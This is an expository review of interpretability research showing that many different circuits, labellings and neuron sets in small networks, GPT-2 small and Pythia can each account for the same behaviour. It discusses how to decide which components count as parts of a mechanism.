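In a very small network, researchers can list all the candidates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or, then searched it in two ways. (The same group later measured how much attribution scores vary.)

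In the first search, the researchers started with locations in the network. They ran every possible combination of neurons and connections as a separate network and kept the ones that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they listed the consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates. In the second search, they started with an algorithm, a way to build exclusive or (XOR) from simpler gates, and looked for neurons that could stand for each gate. A match had to hold under intervention, so changing those neurons had to change the output exactly as changing the gate would.

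| Held fixed | Still open | Result for one network |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Which circuit produces it | 85 circuits |
| One circuit | Which gate each neuron computes | 536 labellings per circuit, on average |
| The behaviour | Which algorithm the network follows | Both of the algorithms they tested |
| One algorithm | Where the network carries it out | Several places, with 159 for the two algorithms together |

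A neuron can have two labels if, for example, its value is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if we count 0.5 as "on" and AND if we count it as "off". The labels of later neurons have to fit whichever we choose. This rules out some combinations of labels, but hundreds per circuit remained in this network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the largest circuits. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. In a network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell images of 0 from images of 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

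These totals overstate the disagreement. A working circuit will often still work with a harmless extra connection, and the result counts as another circuit. With only four possible inputs, the tests also rule out few circuits. The two algorithms are more troubling than the totals, because both matched the same network perfectly under intervention and preferring the sparsest explanation didn't single one out.

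Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that different explanations pass the same tests. An explanation that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough for their purposes, even if another would work equally well. But the difference matters if we want to know which neurons are parts of a behaviour, since one valid circuit can include a neuron that another leaves out.

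### Two circuits for Mary and John

Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2 small, so Chen and colleagues searched for different ones deliberately. They ran DiscoGP, which trains a mask over the edges, and then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges that earlier circuits contained:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set of edges already used, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that the new mask keeps edge $e$.

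For the Mary-and-John task, this produced circuit A, with 1,158 edges, and circuit B, with 1,289. With everything outside it set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt, as the full model did. The two circuits shared only 96 edges.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Edges of A and B | 4.1% |
| Edges of two random sets of the same sizes | about 1.9% |
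| Edges of two circuits found without the penalty | 18.5% |
| Components of A and B | 64.2% |
| Two random sets of components of the same sizes | about 54% |

(The two figures for random sets are the overlaps we would expect by chance, given the sizes of the circuits.)

A and B share few edges but many components. Each circuit uses roughly 70% of the model's components, so the two differ mainly in how they connect them. Two lists of heads would therefore differ much less than two lists of edges, which matters for a claim about heads, such as the one Wang and colleagues made in 2022. But we learn little about which components matter from a circuit that uses 70% of them.

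The pattern also appeared on eight other tasks, where pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small shared between 5% and 11% of their edges and every circuit got at least 91% of prompts right. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, although its circuits for the Mary-and-John task got only about 80% of prompts right on average.

Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for the Mary-and-John task, averaging 929 edges each. Together the circuits contained 7,382 edges, or 23% of the graph, and only 11 edges were in all 20. These 11 look like a very small core, because they were enough on their own to get more than 90% of prompts right, and 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20. Chen and colleagues instead take the small number as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core.

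### Three edges and no indispensable one

Starting from those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that still worked. They found one with three edges, which got 86.7% of prompts right. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

This is strange, because head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer in the intact model. The zeros probably explain it. With nothing reaching its query and key inputs, the head attends equally to all positions. Its output is then an average over the whole sentence, in which "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. Since the head lowers the logit of any name it attends to, it lowers "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If this is right, the circuit solves the task by picking the name that appears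 less often.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, leaving everything else running:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

So no single edge is necessary. It is hard to see why the second removal does so much damage, because the three edges form one chain and removing any of them already breaks it. The drop must therefore involve other routes that use the same components. It is also surprising that cutting the embedding's direct route to the first MLP has almost no effect, since ablating the whole MLP reversed the model's preference in the 2022 study.

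When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, it no longer found a circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task, but it did find sparse, accurate circuits for each name order separately. They conclude that no edge is required by every valid mechanism, and that the three edges look essential only if we treat the two name orders as one task.

However, splitting the task by name order also makes it easier. In "Mary and John" sentences where John gives the drink, the right answer is always the first name, and in the other order it is always the second. A circuit for one order could therefore choose correctly by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice. The alternative circuits show that GPT-2 small can choose a name without these edges, but they may not work on the original task.

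### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits should be expected. The idea is that every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so different selections can have the same total. If four edges contribute 1, 6, 3 and 4 to a logit difference, the first two and the last two both give 7. (They call this superposition, though the argument only needs contributions to add up, not more features than dimensions.)

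The proof has four steps:

1. Treat the effect of a circuit on the logits as the sum of a fixed contribution from each edge.
2. Divide the space of possible totals into small boxes, and count the boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must share one.
3. If there are enough circuits per box, at least two in the same box must have little overlap.
4. If the full model's top answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences in the logits don't change which answer wins.

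For circuits with $s$ out of $E$ edges, the second step works when

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

where $B$ is the largest contribution an edge can make, $\delta$ is the width of a box, and $D$ is the number of logits under study multiplied by the number of prompts.

The proof's assumptions are demanding. Its first step ignores normalisation and treats the network as linear around the full model's activations. That is reasonable for a small change, but these circuits remove about 97% of the edges. The counting condition is also hard to meet in the simplified graph that the proof uses. GPT-2 small has only 156 edges in that graph, so there are fewer than $10^{46}$ circuits of any one size. With ten boxes per dimension, 46 prompts would be enough for the boxes to outnumber the circuits, even if we tracked only the logit difference. The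 condition is easier to meet in the finer graph used in the experiments, because that graph has more possible circuits.

Another, more basic gap is that two circuits that share a box agree with each other but could both disagree with the full model. The proof rules this out by separately assuming that pruning changes the logits by less than half of the margin. It therefore shows that if sparse circuits are faithful and numerous enough, some of them will differ greatly. It doesn't show that GPT-2 small contains such circuits, so we have to rely on the experiments for that.

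### Does the intact network compute this way?

A mask over GPT-2 small has 32,491 trainable settings, and zeroing whatever the mask removes puts the remaining components in a state that no prompt would produce. The combination could create a computation that the intact network never performs. Makelov and colleagues found something similar when a search for a single direction turned up a pathway that is normally dormant.

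The three-edge circuit seems to be a case of this, if the explanation above is right. Circuits A and B raise a different doubt. When Chen and colleagues ran the network without A's edges, it got only 46% of prompts right, which is no better than guessing. B works alone, yet here the network failed with 1,193 of B's edges, or 93%, still in place. Either B needs the 96 edges it shares with A, or the other edges in the network disrupt it. In both cases, B could not take over in the intact model if A were removed. DiscoGP's completeness term also trains for the network to fail once the circuit is removed.

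Comparing the methods that Chen and colleagues ran on the Mary-and-John task shows how much the search method matters. They varied the random seed for the trained masks and the order of the heads for ACDC.

| Search | Edges in an average circuit | Edges in every circuit | Share of the average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with the overlap penalty, zeros | 929 | 11 | 1% |
| DiscoGP without the penalty, zeros | 987 | 20 | 2% |
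| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 14% |
| ACDC, values from other prompts | 353 | 174 | 49% |
| Edge Pruning, trained to prefer the right name | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match all the model's outputs | 499 | 226 | 45% |

The comparison is rough because the number of edges shared by all runs can only fall as runs are added. But almost half of an average circuit recurs in every run when the search uses realistic replacement values and requires the circuit to match the model's whole output distribution. Very little recurs when the search uses zeros and the circuit only has to rank the right name above the wrong one. The near-total lack of overlap therefore depends largely on using a permissive test.

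Some variation remains after these changes. On average, half of an ACDC circuit doesn't recur in every run, even though ACDC doesn't train a mask. To find out how much a trained mask can achieve by itself, researchers could run the same mask-training search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If that search also found 1,000-edge circuits that chose the right name, finding them in the trained model would mean little.

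### Different edges, same computation

In their main study, Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which doesn't train masks, and replaced activations with values from other prompts instead of zeros. They changed only how common the words in the prompts were. In the copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word and ten other words, then sees the first five again and has to produce the target. They used four word-frequency bands and a mixed condition, drew three datasets for each, and ran the search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

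The circuits looked specialised by word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and two from different bands by 0.366. The gap was small in every model but larger than expected by chance. This result alone might suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in.

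| Edges | What they do |
|---|---|
| Found in all five conditions | Recover 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with less in larger models |
| Found in most conditions | Recover at least 99% in the four models above 70 million parameters |
| Found in one condition only | Recover nothing alone |

They then added the edges found in only one condition to those found in all five. Accuracy rose on the words those edges came from, but it rose 81% to 97% as much on the other words. Adding the same number of random edges barely helped. Only 1% to 2% of the single-condition edges reappeared in all three repeated searches. These edges do improve accuracy, but their effect has little to do with word frequency, and the search could have picked others. Swapping internal activations between frequency bands also suggested that their representations are interchangeable.

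A null result like this is convincing only if the method could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same analysis detected the difference.

Whole circuits were less interchangeable than the shared edges. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words got 92% of the common-word prompts right, while circuits found on common words got 72% of the rarer-word prompts right. This is probably because the rarer-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry was mostly reversed.

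### Circuits that were not interchangeable

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, appears to have reached the opposite conclusion. He asked whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way if they chose different but defensible settings, as they might when documenting a system under the EU's AI Act. He used GPT-2 small and, again, the Mary and John task. He varied the scoring method, the ablation, the contrasting prompts, the measure, the cut-off, the version of the prompts and the random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

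The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Large circuits concentrated in the early layers were the most common, at 41%, followed by small circuits concentrated in the late layers, at 28%. Even when two circuits were the same size, they were concentrated in different thirds of the model 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random sets of edges.

Mahale then checked whether the circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly what their success rates would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. He concludes that the circuits can't be different versions of one mechanism.

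Most of the disagreement between the two papers comes from which circuits they compare. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same method and settings for every circuit within a model, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of words. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and his smallest circuits got 51% of prompts right, which is so close to guessing that two such circuits will agree at chance level whatever the network does.

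Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which got about 95% right. This result is harder to dismiss, but it concerns only the few prompts that a circuit gets wrong. Two unrelated circuits with 95% accuracy would agree on about 90% of prompts, and these agreed on 92%. They failed on different prompts, which could happen even if they shared a mechanism, provided each had lost different supporting edges. The results are consistent if circuits that pass the same demanding test can be versions of one mechanism, but circuits that were only produced with reasonable settings need not be. Mahale's figures also come from one model and one task, so they are limited evidence about circuits in general.

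### Disjoint neurons that flip an answer

Researchers can test every subset of a group of components in a language model if the group is small enough, as Yavuz did in his second study. He used questions with two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, he chose 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets by copying in the neurons' values from a run on the first step alone ("Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?"). The answer counts as flipped if the model comes to prefer "France" to "Paris".

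| Model | Questions that all 12 neurons flip | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Questions with disjoint subsets that each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

For 17 of the 28 questions, two sets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer, whereas twelve random neurons never flipped one.

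Finding disjoint sets that each flip the answer doesn't mean that the model has two mechanisms for it, because neurons whose effects simply add up can produce such sets when the margin is small. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin between "Paris" and "France" by 0.6. If the margin is 2, any four neurons flip the answer, and the 12 contain three separate groups of four. If the margin is 4, it takes seven, and any two groups of seven must overlap. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, since summing their separate effects predicted most of the variation between subsets.

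The example also implies that disjoint subsets should be common when the model is unsure. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, and in 4 of 13 with a larger margin. He calls this exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing the results for one model. He also used the margin to identify the disjoint subsets, and did not check what the model then wrote.

His test differs from the others in this section because his sets only have to change an answer, not produce one as circuits do. Copying in values from an unrelated question also removed most of the margin, so part of the effect is plain disruption. A neuron in a subset that flips the answer makes a causal difference, but it need not encode "France".

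### Every set, most sets or some

If several sets pass, a component could count as a part when it belongs to every passing set, to most of them, or to at least one.

| Rule | OR gate with both inputs on | Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits | Bayat Makou and colleagues' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every set | Neither input | 11 edges, which get over 90% of prompts right | Edges that recover 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy |
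| Most sets | Depends on the search | – | Edges that recover at least 99% in the four larger models |
| At least one set | Both inputs | 7,382 edges | Adds many edges that don't recur when the search is repeated |

Counting only the components in **every set** identifies those that all the alternatives use. But it excludes any component with a substitute, so the OR gate has no parts. The list can also only shrink as researchers find more circuits, and the loss can be large. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest models, the edges common to all conditions recovered as little as 14% of the circuits' accuracy.

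**Most sets** gives the best working circuit in their study and removes edges that a search picked up by chance. Its weakness is that it counts how often a search selects a component. ACDC keeps whichever input of an OR gate it tests last. If the order never changes, the same input is kept every time and passes even the strictest rule, while the other, equivalent input fails all three. If researchers shuffle the order, each input appears in about half of the circuits, even though the network hasn't changed.

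Counting every component that belongs to **at least one set** as a part handles substitutes correctly, but only if each set is minimal. Otherwise, adding any idle edge to a passing circuit gives another passing circuit, and the idle edge counts as a part. The total of 7,382 edges is probably inflated in this way, since 11 of them account for most of the behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra edges may be noise.

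With minimal sets, this rule resembles No De-Coupling, under which the two kidneys both count as parts although they may belong to different minimal sets. But under No De-Coupling, nobody can change the phenomenon without changing something in the set. A circuit only has to reproduce the behaviour while substitute values replace the rest of the network, and a researcher may still be able to change the behaviour in the intact network through an edge outside the circuit. Membership in a passing circuit is therefore a weaker reason to call something a part than membership in a set that meets No De-Coupling.

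The choice also depends on the purpose, as it does with a cut-off for scores. Researchers who want to disable a behaviour can count every component that appears in at least one minimal set. Those who want to describe how the model usually works can start with the components that appear in most sets, if they vary the search enough to make that frequency meaningful. In both cases, they should check that the components carry the relevant signal in the intact network. That check would probably exclude the counting role of head 10.7 under either rule.

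### When two circuits are one mechanism

None of the three rules distinguishes two routes for one computation from two different computations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a definition that could help. Two interpretations are equivalent if they describe exactly the same models. The definition compares what the interpretations require of a network, so two circuits with different edges can count as one mechanism.

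The definition comes with a test that doesn't require writing down the algorithm. For each of two models, the researchers make variants by disturbing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't alter the mechanism. They then check whether two variants of the same model have more similar internal representations than two variants of different models. Representations count as similar if a linear transformation turns one into the other. If the mechanisms match, the same-model pair should be more similar about half of the time, and the score is close to 1. If the same-model pair is always more similar, the score is 0.

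The researchers tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. Models that shared an algorithm scored high, while the average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

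The test would need adapting to compare two circuits, A and B, in one model. Researchers could make one set of variants by disturbing everything outside A and another by disturbing everything outside B, then check whether the representations still match. But the test requires knowing which components lie outside the mechanism, which is still in question when A and B contain different components. A high score would also be weak evidence if the disturbances were too mild to change anything.

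A more direct approach is to look for inputs on which the two circuits should behave differently. If the three-edge circuit counts names, it should have almost no basis for choosing between two names that each occur twice. In tests by Rai and colleagues, GPT-2 small got 68.4% of such sentences right. If the three-edge circuit fell to about 50% on them, that would be good evidence that it works differently from the full model, even though the two usually give the same answer on the standard sentences.
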